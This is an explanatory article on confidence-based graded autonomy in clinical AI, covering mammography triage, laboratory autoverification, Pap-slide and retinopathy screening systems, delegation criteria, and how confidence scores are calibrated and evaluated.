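# Confidence-based graded autonomy in clinical AI

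## What it means for a clinical AI to act according to its confidence

Confidence-based graded autonomy divides diagnostic work between a computer system and clinicians. The system scores every case, acts alone when the score leaves little doubt, and passes the remaining cases to a human. Breast screening is the clearest example. Software gives a symptom-free woman's routine mammogram, an X-ray of both breasts, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show cancer. When the number is very low, the software files a report of "normal" and no radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) opens the exam. When the number is in the middle of the range, a radiologist reads the exam and decides. The Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for such a product in September 2026, a first for breast screening according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE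 mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The number in this example is a risk score, an estimate of how likely disease is. A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the system's own answer is to be right. A risk score near 0 or 1 amounts to a confident answer and one in the middle to a doubtful answer, but some systems compute confidence separately. Either score can be taken at face value only if it is well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the cases given a 10% risk of disease should turn out to have it. Passing a case to a clinician for a decision is called referral; machine learning papers also use the terms deferral and abstention.

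### The action tiers

A system can have more responses open to it than "report" and "refer". Each level of action is an action tier, and the score at which a case moves from one tier to another is a threshold. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, described a scheme that gets several tiers out of one risk score and two thresholds. An exam that scores below the lower threshold counts as confidently normal, one above the upper threshold as confidently suspicious, and everything between as doubtful. From most autonomy to least, the tiers that a designer can attach to such bands are:

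- Automatic report. The AI's result takes effect and no clinician looks at the case. The cases handled like this form the autonomous tier.
- Prepared report. The AI marks the case as normal or fills in a normal report, and a clinician still has to look and sign.
- Flag for review. The clinician sees the AI's finding while reading the case, and decides.
- Safety net. The clinician reads without help, and an alert appears only if the clinician calls a case normal that the AI scores as highly suspicious.
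- Silent handover. The case goes to the clinician without comment from the AI.

Leibig and colleagues handed over doubtful exams silently because showing a weak guess can mislead the radiologist. People tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. The researchers' scheme also hands over suspicious exams silently, and its safety net applies after the radiologist's reading.

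In the mammography schemes, only a normal result becomes final without human review. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) explain in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that some outputs have more serious consequences than others, and that a clinician should review an abnormal finding even when the AI's confidence is high. Automating abnormal results would also gain little, because a woman with a suspicious mammogram goes on to further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which clinicians have to do anyway.

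### Autonomy of a device and autonomy in a case

Developers and regulators usually sort medical AI into assistive and autonomous products. In 2020 Bitterman, Aerts and Mak argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that two categories were too few, and proposed a graded scale modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022), which opposes full automation in medicine, lists the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A product's level depends on who watches for medical events and responds to them, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow the range of diseases, health systems and patients is. At level 3, conditional automation, a clinician stands by as the backup, and Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed that liability for an error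 depend on whether the AI made it directly or the clinician made it after stepping in. They doubted that anyone would safely reach level 5 soon, because developers would have to repeat the clinical testing for each new specialty and population.

Other writers have since drawn up similar scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts with passive instruments at level 0. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) distinguishes assisting, partially automated and fully automated systems for the purposes of European data protection law.

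All of these scales give one level to a whole product, which suits a regulator or a court but describes the mammogram reader badly. That system has complete authority over one woman's exam and none over the next, depending only on the score. Van Kolfschooten's middle category comes close to capturing this, since one of its examples is a system that shows the image to a health professional only in borderline cases. Jia and colleagues decide case by case, using delegation criteria to send each patient down one of three pathways: AI only, clinician only, or both together. Confidence is one of several criteria. A patient's history, or a type of tumour that the tool is known to miss, can make a "normal" from the AI unsafe to rely on, however confident it is.

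Autonomy can also grow over time. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes staged autonomy, in which a system starts by observing, then makes recommendations that humans review, and gains limited powers to act only as evidence of its reliability builds up. Staged autonomy is compatible with deciding case by case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied Vara's software at 12 German sites when it could only tag exams as normal, and radiologists still read every tagged exam. Under the new certification, the software sorts exams in much the same way, but its "normal" classification can be the final report.

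### The reasons for the design

Supporters of graded autonomy usually cite staff shortages first. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over half of UK radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, but nearly three quarters of those report no effect on their workload. One likely explanation is that a radiologist still has to look at every image.

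Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this effectively doubles the labour on exams that are overwhelmingly negative. Vara puts the share of normal exams at around 97%, and Eisemann and colleagues found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 commentary from a Northwestern University radiology laboratory, calls full autonomy in medicine a phantom, but even it accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume classification of this kind.

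The saving in reading time is proportionally smaller than the number of exams, though, because plainly normal exams are quick to read. In the German study, radiologists using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged exams made up 59% of that group's total but, by these figures, only about 46% of its reading time.

Another argument is that humans and machines make different mistakes, so together they can do better than either alone. There is decent evidence that their mistakes differ. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* looked at 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. On the mammograms, AI and radiologists both found 205, the AI alone found 66, radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between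 AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those humans missed. But their mistakes also overlap considerably. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on the 13 malignant lesions that the AI failed to locate.

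The case for an autonomous tier rests on the claim that the AI is better than a radiologist on the exams it is confident about. It isn't enough for the AI and the radiologist to make different mistakes. That helps when two readers look at the same exam, or when each exam goes to whichever reader is better at that sort of exam, but when the AI reports alone, nobody catches the cancer that only a radiologist would have seen. Leibig and colleagues tested the claim on past exams from two German screening sites that had played no part in developing the algorithm. Reading every exam alone, the AI did worse than the average single radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers against 87.2%, and correctly passed 91.3% of the healthy women against 93.4%. On the exams it was confident about, it did better than the radiologists. Combining the AI's confident answers with the radiologists' decisions on everything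 else raised cancer detection by 2.6 percentage points over the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women correctly passed by 1.0 point.

That result supports the idea, but it came from a simulation, funded by Vara, in which every confident AI answer was treated as final. The data also included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, which excludes interval cancers, those that surface between rounds after a normal report.

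### Measuring an AI that clears cases

An invented example illustrates the measures used to judge these systems. A programme examines 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The AI clears 6,000 exams as normal and refers the other 4,000 to radiologists. Two of the cleared women have cancer. The last column of the table shows the results if a system cleared 6,000 exams at random.

| Measure | Meaning | The AI | Random clearing |
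|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who have the disease | 60 of 10,000 (0.6%) | 0.6% |
| Coverage | Share of all cases that the AI handles alone | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 60% |
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients whom the system does not clear | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Miss rate | Share of diseased patients whom the autonomous tier reports as normal | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
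| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the system clears | 5,998 of 9,940 (60.3%) | 5,964 of 9,940 (60%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of normal reports that are correct | 5,998 of 6,000 (99.97%) | 5,964 of 6,000 (99.4%) |
| Risk per cleared exam | Chance that a woman with a normal report has cancer | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 167 |

A specificity of 60% is harmless here because a radiologist reads the scans of the other 3,942 healthy women. It would be far too low for a test that sent every woman with a positive result straight to biopsy.

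The row to be wary of is negative predictive value. Random clearing misses 36 of the 60 cancers and is still right 99.4% of the time. The arithmetic behind this is short:

negative predictive value = 1 − (miss rate × prevalence ÷ coverage)

If a system picks which exams to clear at random, its miss rate equals its coverage, and its accuracy on the cleared cases is 1 minus the prevalence. When 0.6% of patients are ill, that accuracy is 99.4%, only 0.6 percentage points below a perfect system's. If 30% of patients were ill, random clearing would be right only 70% of the time, and a figure of 99% would be impressive. In screening, a vendor's statement that its AI is "more than 99% accurate on the cases it clears" is therefore weak evidence that the AI performs well.

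Comparing the miss rate with the coverage is far more informative than a predictive value. The AI in the example cleared 60% of the exams but only 3.3% of the cancers, 18 times fewer cancers than if it had cleared the same number of exams at random. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

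Two misses are also too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. With 2 of 60 cancers missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%, so results from a programme of this size cannot show whether a system is excellent or poor. The German study is large enough to give a more precise estimate. Its software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 exams as normal, including those of 45 of the 2,881 women with detected cancers. This is a miss rate of 1.6%, or about 1 missed cancer per 5,800 tagged exams. Tagging the same number of exams at random would have missed about 1,635 cancers. However, these figures exclude cancers that the AI tagged as normal and the radiologists also overlooked, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

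### The score, the threshold and the human reader

Whether such a system is safe comes down to three questions, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

A low risk score can be wrong. The two women in the example whose cancers went unseen had very low scores, so to the system their exams looked the same as clearly normal ones. *The Clinician's Veto*, a 2026 paper on AI that prescribes drugs, argues that when no clinician is present at the first decision, only the confidence estimate can trigger a human review. Confident errors may also be concentrated in certain patients. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography studies, describes one study in which the AI scored 7 of 68 cancers as low risk. Six of the seven were masses with spiky edges in women with dense breasts. Seven cases are too few to establish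 a pattern, but they are a reason to check which patients' cancers are missed.

The same confidence score can produce a cautious system or a bold one, depending on the threshold. When Leibig and colleagues set the lower threshold to keep 99% of cancers out of the cleared group in their tuning data, the AI correctly cleared 44.5% of exams at the two outside sites. With the threshold set to keep out 95% of cancers, it correctly cleared 73.8%. Choosing between those settings means weighing missed cancers against radiologists' time, and people would still have to make that choice with a better score.

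The outcome also depends on how well radiologists read the exams the AI leaves to them. In the example, they receive 4,000 exams containing 58 cancers, so the prevalence among the exams they read rises from 0.6% to 1.45%. A single reader who finds 87% of those cancers, about the average in Leibig and colleagues' outside data, misses seven or eight, which is more than the AI missed in the 6,000 exams it cleared. The 87% comes from radiologists who were reading the full caseload, including the easy exams, and the simulation assumed that they would read the harder remainder just as well.

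## Rules fixed in advance: cut-offs, exclusions and quality checks

The simplest way to decide when a machine may act alone is to write down the conditions beforehand. The machine acts on cases that meet every condition and passes the rest to a person. Hospital laboratories have handled blood tests this way for many years, using rules that involve no estimate of confidence.

### Blood results released unseen

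A large laboratory produces far more results than its staff can inspect one at a time. With autoverification, software compares each result with a list of rules and releases it to the doctor unseen if it breaks none of them. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, a 2026 paper, describes a typical sequence:

1. Quality control. The laboratory monitors the analyser every day. If its performance becomes unstable and staff cannot correct it, the software holds back patients' results.
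2. Instrument flags. The analyser signals a clot, a bubble, too little sample or a mechanical fault, and the software holds back that result.
3. Limit check. The result has to fall inside a range that the laboratory worked out from six years of its own patients' results and then reviewed with endocrinologists.
4. Delta check. The result must not differ too much from the same patient's previous one.

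The delta check needs a definition of "too much". Laboratories often use the reference change value (RCV), the largest change that measurement error and normal variation within one person would plausibly produce:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analyser's variation between repeat measurements and CVi is the person's own variation, both in per cent. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary, and z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence.

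For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, the laboratory in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* arrived at a limit of 8.5% for the relative change from a patient's previous result. It also tried a fixed limit of 0.5 percentage points. A rise from 10.0% to 10.6% passes the first rule and fails the second. In the laboratory's data, 1,618 patients had results that passed the 8.5% rule but changed by more than 0.5 points. The system released between 78.8% and 83.7% of results without a human check, depending on its version.

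*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes the original system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, which had 359 rules for 60 tests and held up any report that broke even one. Nearly two thirds of the rules concerned the instrument's alarms and measuring range, and only four compared one test with another.

### Cervical slides that no one reads

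AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, applied the same approach to images. In a traditional Pap test, a technician searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its precursors. In May 1998 AutoPap became the first computer-assisted device approved for this job by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*. It ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells, and the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, needed no human review. At least 15% got a second manual review. The approval notice, reproduced in the device database beudamed, also excluded any slide that the laboratory had marked as high risk.

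*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a randomised trial in Greater Manchester, tested AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, and a rival system. It analysed 72,837 samples from the English screening programme. Staff read two thirds of them twice, once by hand and once with one of the two systems. The assisted reader looked at 10 or 22 small areas that the machine picked out, and examined the whole slide only if something there seemed abnormal. The researchers counted how many lesions each method found of grade CIN2 or worse, the precancerous changes that warrant treatment.

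Assisted reading raised productivity by 60–80% but found 8% fewer of these lesions than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The researchers re-examined 61 lesions that only manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to a reader who failed to recognise them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting assisted reading.

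FocalPoint's "no further review" category did much better. It contained 4,569 of 20,882 slides (21.9%) but only 10 of the 321 lesions (3.1%). Eight of those ten came from samples outside routine screening. Among routine samples, the machine set aside 21.7% of slides and missed 2 of 222 lesions (0.9%). Setting aside the same share at random would have missed about 48. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.2%, and the count excludes lesions that every method overlooked.

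A quick human check of the cleared slides would have added very little. The rapid reviewers flagged 26 of them as possibly abnormal, but the worst lesion among those was too mild to need treatment. They missed all four of the most serious lesions in the cleared group.

Leaving the slides unread also saved money, although Kitchener and colleagues calculated that reading them would be worthwhile for a health service willing to pay £2,500 per extra lesion found. That calculation included the non-routine samples, where most of the misses were.

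These percentages apply only to slides that the machine could process. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of 9,665 specimens, AutoPap could not process 977 (10.1%), 12 of which were abnormal. The researchers excluded these 977 from their analysis, but a working laboratory has to have someone read them.

Screening now produces far fewer of the plainly normal slides that suited this design. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* explains that women in the Netherlands first have a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and laboratories examine cells only from those who test positive. According to FDA documents, Genius, a newer cervical AI system, leaves the interpretation of its images to cytologists and pathologists.

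### IDx-DR and the rejection of poor photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, may lead to blindness. IDx-DR screens for it using photographs of the back of the eye. In 2018 the FDA authorised the system as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to the 2026 review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

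Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. One IDx-DR algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they pass, a second algorithm looks for disease. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back for another test later. Unlike the mammography schemes, IDx-DR has no middle band for doubtful cases, and it withholds an answer only when the photographs are inadequate.

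*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The manufacturer funded the trial, which enrolled 900 participants at ten US primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. If the software rejected the photographs three times, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts. A specialist reading centre then graded separate, wider photographs and retinal scans without knowing the AI's results. An outside contractor kept the software locked throughout.

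Of the 852 participants with a completed grading, 819 (96.1%) got an answer from the AI. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Another 40 people had no usable grading from the reading centre. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, or about 13%, compared with 1.6% for the software in the German mammography study. But usual care for diabetic eye disease also misses many cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of cases when judged by the same standard. The AI detected all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced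 stage.

A rejected photograph must not count as a normal result. Ten of the 33 people whose photographs the software rejected had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher proportion than among those who got a result. If clinics treated these 33 people as healthy, sensitivity would fall to about 83%. The FDA warns in its decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, that a patient with no result even after eye drops may have sight-threatening disease. It tells clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result.

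The share of usable photographs depends heavily on the retry procedure. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital, with no eye drops and no retakes once the software had rejected a set. Of these patients, 63.4% got a diagnosis. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set from the remaining 10.5%. The American trial reached 96.1%, but only 64.7% of its participants completed the photographs at the first attempt. Most of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the retakes and the drops.

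Older patients and those with cataracts or small pupils were the most likely to get no result, as were some of the sickest. Staff failed to take a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. With practice, one medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

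### Delegation criteria and the COBIx workflow

IDx-DR's conditions concern the photograph and the type of patient. Jia and colleagues propose a broader set of delegation criteria and apply it to COBIx, an AI tool that examines biopsies from the colon and rectum. COBIx classifies each slide as normal or places it in one of four abnormal categories, based on whether the abnormality is neoplastic (a growth that is or may become cancer) and whether it is urgent.

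| Factor | What the designers have to settle | Rule for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Which inputs, outputs and patients the tool is for | Adults' colon and rectal biopsies with the standard stain |
| Clinical context | What the tool cannot know from its input | Transplant patients go to a pathologist; a "normal" must agree with the endoscopy |
| Criticality of the decision | Which outputs matter too much to automate | A pathologist reviews every abnormal result |
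| Confidence score | Whether the score predicts errors, and what cut-off to use | Only a confident "normal" can lead to an automatic report |
| Failure modes of the AI | Which conditions the tool tends to miss | If doctors suspect a condition that the tool misses, a pathologist reads the slide |
| Failure modes of humans | Where clinicians tend to go wrong | None yet, because pathologists' errors are too varied and poorly defined |

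The designers first consider the type of task. Reading images suits delegation better than intensive care does, because an intensive care patient's condition can change from hour to hour. The designers then weigh the other five factors together, with no fixed order of importance.

For example, a colon biopsy might come from a 50-year-old man whose endoscopy looked normal. The slide is in focus and contains enough tissue, and nothing in his history rules out using the tool. COBIx classifies the biopsy as normal with a score above the threshold. Because the endoscopy also looked normal, the case qualifies for the "AI only" pathway, in which the software can issue the report without a pathologist opening the slide.

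Suppose the man once had a stem cell transplant. He could have graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's own tissue. The disease is too rare for COBIx to have learned to detect, so the slide takes the "clinician only" pathway, even if the software would classify it as normal. Folded or blurred slides also take this pathway, as do slides containing tissue from the small bowel.

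In a third version, the slide contains a small patch of high-grade dysplasia, cells that may turn into cancer. COBIx applies a deliberately strict cut-off to such features, so it classifies the whole slide as abnormal even if the area is small. The slide then follows the joint clinician and AI pathway, where the pathologist reads it with the AI's finding on the screen and the urgency category can move it up the queue.

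A pathologist also has to review the slide when COBIx classifies it as normal with high confidence but the endoscopist saw something abnormal. If the score is below the threshold, the pathologist reads the slide and can ask to see the AI's prediction.

This workflow is a design, and Jia and colleagues report no trial of it as a whole. Three of them have ties to the company behind COBIx.

They give two main reasons not to rely on confidence alone. First, a confidence score does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. An AI may give 98% confidence both to a finding of harmless inflammation in one biopsy and to a finding of cancer in another. The chance of error is the same, but a mistake about the second could lead to an unnecessary operation. A system that acts whenever its confidence is high enough would treat the two alike. Second, the score may be wrong in practice, because neural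 networks tend to be overconfident and can give high scores to images unlike any they were trained on.

The first objection is correct but fairly easy to meet. A designer can set a stricter threshold for the more serious result or choose not to automate it at all, and the mammography schemes already leave it unautomated. But no threshold can add information that is missing from the image. If nothing on the slide reveals the transplant, even a perfectly calibrated score for that slide won't take it into account. This is the strongest reason to use written rules alongside a confidence score.

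The comparison with the endoscopy also adds a second source of evidence, so a disease goes undetected only if both the software and the endoscopist miss it. This protects least against diseases that are hard to see by either method. Microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic diarrhoea, usually looks normal through an endoscope, so detecting it depends entirely on COBIx.

### How well written rules hold up

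The safety argument for rules is that people can read them, check whether staff and software followed them, and measure what each one does. In the Manchester trial, for example, restricting "no further review" to routine samples would have reduced the number of unread slides by 18% and the number of missed lesions from ten to two. Anyone can follow that reasoning and repeat the count elsewhere. In the HbA1c laboratory, one logical rule stopped 14.15% of results and the delta check only 1.09%, so staff who wanted to release more results would know to examine the logical rule first.

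A rule such as "leave the lowest-ranked quarter unread" is easy to audit, but it doesn't show why a particular slide scored low enough to fall in that quarter.

Rules also protect only against problems that somebody thought of. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory that had set generous limits for electrolytes such as sodium, widening the normal range to allow for measurement error. Small fluctuations in voltage and water conductivity then shifted some results by too little to trigger the delta check, and the software went on approving them. Staff noticed only because they were still checking every result by hand while they validated the system. IDx-DR has a different gap because it looks only for retinopathy. In its pivotal trial, it did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA responded with a written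 warning that patients should not rely on it for any other disease.

An unchanged cut-off can also become unsuitable if the AI's scores shift. Suppose 60% of exams score below 0.1 and the software clears them. If an update lowers every score a little, the same cut-off might clear 70%, including some exams that the designers meant a person to read. A new scanner can shift scores as well. Jia and colleagues therefore want the delegation criteria reviewed after every update to the AI. The FDA tied IDx-DR to a single camera model, and the summary that Innolitics reproduces refers to a protocol that defines how large a technical change has to be before the company must resubmit the product.

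People usually respond to a failure by tightening a rule, which leaves less for the machine to do. The laboratory with the electrolyte problem narrowed its limits to the normal range, so a person now has to check every abnormal value. Applying several rules together also holds back more results than applying one. If a laboratory holds back the most extreme 5% of results for each of five thyroid hormones, and the five vary independently, it will hold back 23% of complete profiles. In reality, hormone levels tend to move together, so the figure would be lower.

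The maximum share of cases that COBIx could report by itself is lower, because only 30–40% of large bowel biopsies are normal. Suppose that 35% are normal, that 90% of those pass the scope and quality checks, that 85% of those that pass get a confident score, and that 80% of those with a confident score also have a normal endoscopy. The software would then report about 21% of all biopsies by itself, and pathologists would still read the rest.

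## How a confidence score is computed, calibrated and tested

Even when a case passes every written rule, the software needs a confidence score before it can act. The score comes from a neural network, a program with millions of numbers (its weights) that developers tune using images with known diagnoses. The network's raw output must be converted into a reliable probability before a hospital can safely set a threshold on it.

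### From raw output to probability

For each possible answer, the network produces a number known as a logit, which can be negative or positive and has no fixed scale. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for answer k. With two answers, such as "cancer" and "normal", the result depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "normal" is 6 higher, softmax gives "normal" a probability of 99.75% and "cancer" 0.25%. The probability of "cancer" can serve as the risk score, and the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence score.

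Any match between these percentages and real frequencies has to come from training, because the formula does not ensure one. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap between networks' confidence and their accuracy on a standard test with small photographs in 100 categories. The gap averaged 4.9 percentage points for LeNet, a small network of 1990s design. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its gap averaged 16.5 points, and its confidence was nearly always too high.

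Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce −log(p) further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. Large networks have the capacity to do this, and they also give extreme probabilities on new images, where some of their answers are wrong. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep an overconfident one. A recent classifier of everyday images, in *ShiftGuard* (2026), was still overconfident, with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%.

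Developers of medical AI often add another distortion. Because most diseases are rare, they train the network on a higher proportion of diseased images than occurs in practice, or give those images extra weight. Suppose a mammography network is trained on equal numbers of cancers and normal exams and is perfectly calibrated for that mixture. In a screening programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, a score of 50% from this network corresponds to a real risk of 0.6%.

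### Repairing the score

Developers usually leave the network alone and correct its output with a simple function, which they fit on held-out cases with known diagnoses. The common choices are:

- Temperature scaling. This divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax: p_k = exp(z_k/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/T). A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, the 99.75% in the example becomes 95.3%.
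- Platt scaling. For a yes-or-no question with a single logit z, the corrected probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a·z + b))), where a stretches or compresses the scale and b shifts it.
- Isotonic regression. This fits a staircase f that never goes down as the score rises, choosing the steps that minimise Σ(f(p_i) − y_i)². The outcome y_i is 1 if patient i has the disease and 0 otherwise.

Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0. Reductions in medical studies are smaller. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found a median reduction of 56% from temperature scaling, but only 19 of its 78 studies reported any measure of calibration.

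Temperature scaling alone is often not enough for a disease score. A score of 50% stays at 50% whatever the value of T, because a logit difference of zero stays zero. Platt scaling also adds a constant, b, to the logit difference, so it can correct the network that was trained on too high a proportion of cancers, with b at about −5.1.

Isotonic regression can follow a curve of almost any shape, but it is risky at the low end of the scale, where the autonomous tier lies. If the 3,000 lowest-scoring exams in the held-out set contain no cancer, the fitted step function gives them a risk of exactly zero, although a true risk of 1 in 1,000 would also be compatible with that result. Every calibration method needs more data when the disease is rare. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, fitted their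 correction on 200 images at a time, most of them malignant, whereas 200 screening mammograms would contain about one cancer.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

A score can be unreliable because the image is ambiguous, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a mole may look so much like an early melanoma that no amount of training would let the network distinguish them. A score can also be unreliable because the network trained on too few similar cases. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. Softmax scores don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because they always add up to 100% across the network's possible answers, even for an image unlike anything in the training set.

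One way to detect unfamiliar images is to check whether several versions of the network agree. For a deep ensemble, developers train the same design several times, often five, from different random starting weights. For Monte Carlo dropout, they train one network while switching off random parts of it, and keep doing so after training as they run each image perhaps 50 times. This approximates a Bayesian calculation, which treats each weight as a range of plausible values instead of a fixed number, as the tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) explains. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026) used evidential learning, in which a single run gives both a probability and an estimate of how much evidence supports it.

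The usual way to split the uncertainty starts from entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

H(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' H(p)

Suppose four networks all give a lesion a 50% risk. The entropy of the average and the entropy of each network are both 0.69, so the disagreement is zero, which points to an ambiguous image. Now suppose two networks give 5% and two give 95%. The average is still 50%, but the entropy of each network is only 0.20. The disagreement is therefore 0.49, which points to a lack of training data.

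The split is much less clean in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that no existing method separated the two kinds of uncertainty, because the two estimates rose and fell together. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reached the same conclusion about two common approaches. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) applied several methods to the same photographs of skin lesions, and the share of uncertainty attributed to lack of knowledge ranged from practically zero to 39%, depending on the method. Separating the two matters less for referral, since an uncertain case goes to a clinician whatever the cause, than for deciding whether to retake the photograph or collect more training data.

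A more serious problem is that all the versions can make the same mistake. Koole and colleagues found that uncertainty fell and overconfidence peaked on the lesions that nearly every model misclassified. They also noticed that almost all the lesions most confidently classified as non-malignant had a measurement marker beside them. The networks had apparently learned to treat the marker as a sign of a harmless lesion, although clinicians tend to measure lesions that worry them. More networks trained on the same photographs would probably have the same flaw.

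### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The evaluator groups cases by score and plots the average score in each group against the share of cases that turned out to have the disease. For a perfectly calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ n) × |observed rate in band b − average score in band b|

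Here n_b is the number of cases in band b and n is the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower values are better for both measures. The Brier score also improves when a system separates sick from healthy patients more sharply, so it does not measure calibration alone.

*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (Prat, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) treats an ECE below 0.10 as acceptable for classifying images. That standard is far too lax for screening, because a program that ignored the mammogram and gave every woman a 0% risk would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.006.

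Even a tiny ECE can hide a dangerous error. In this invented example, a system scores 10,000 exams, 60 of them with cancer, and clears any exam with a stated risk below 0.2%.

| Stated risk | Exams | Cancers expected from the score | Actual cancers | Actual risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% | Clear |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.4% | Clear |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 | 15 | 0.5% | Refer |
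| 4.3% | 1,000 | 43 | 40 | 4.0% | Refer |

If each row is one band, the ECE is 0.0006. The average stated risk is 0.6%, which equals the true prevalence. But just below the threshold, the actual risk is four times the stated risk. The hospital expects the autonomous tier to miss 2 of the 60 cancers, but the tier misses 5, a miss rate of 8.3% instead of 3.3%.

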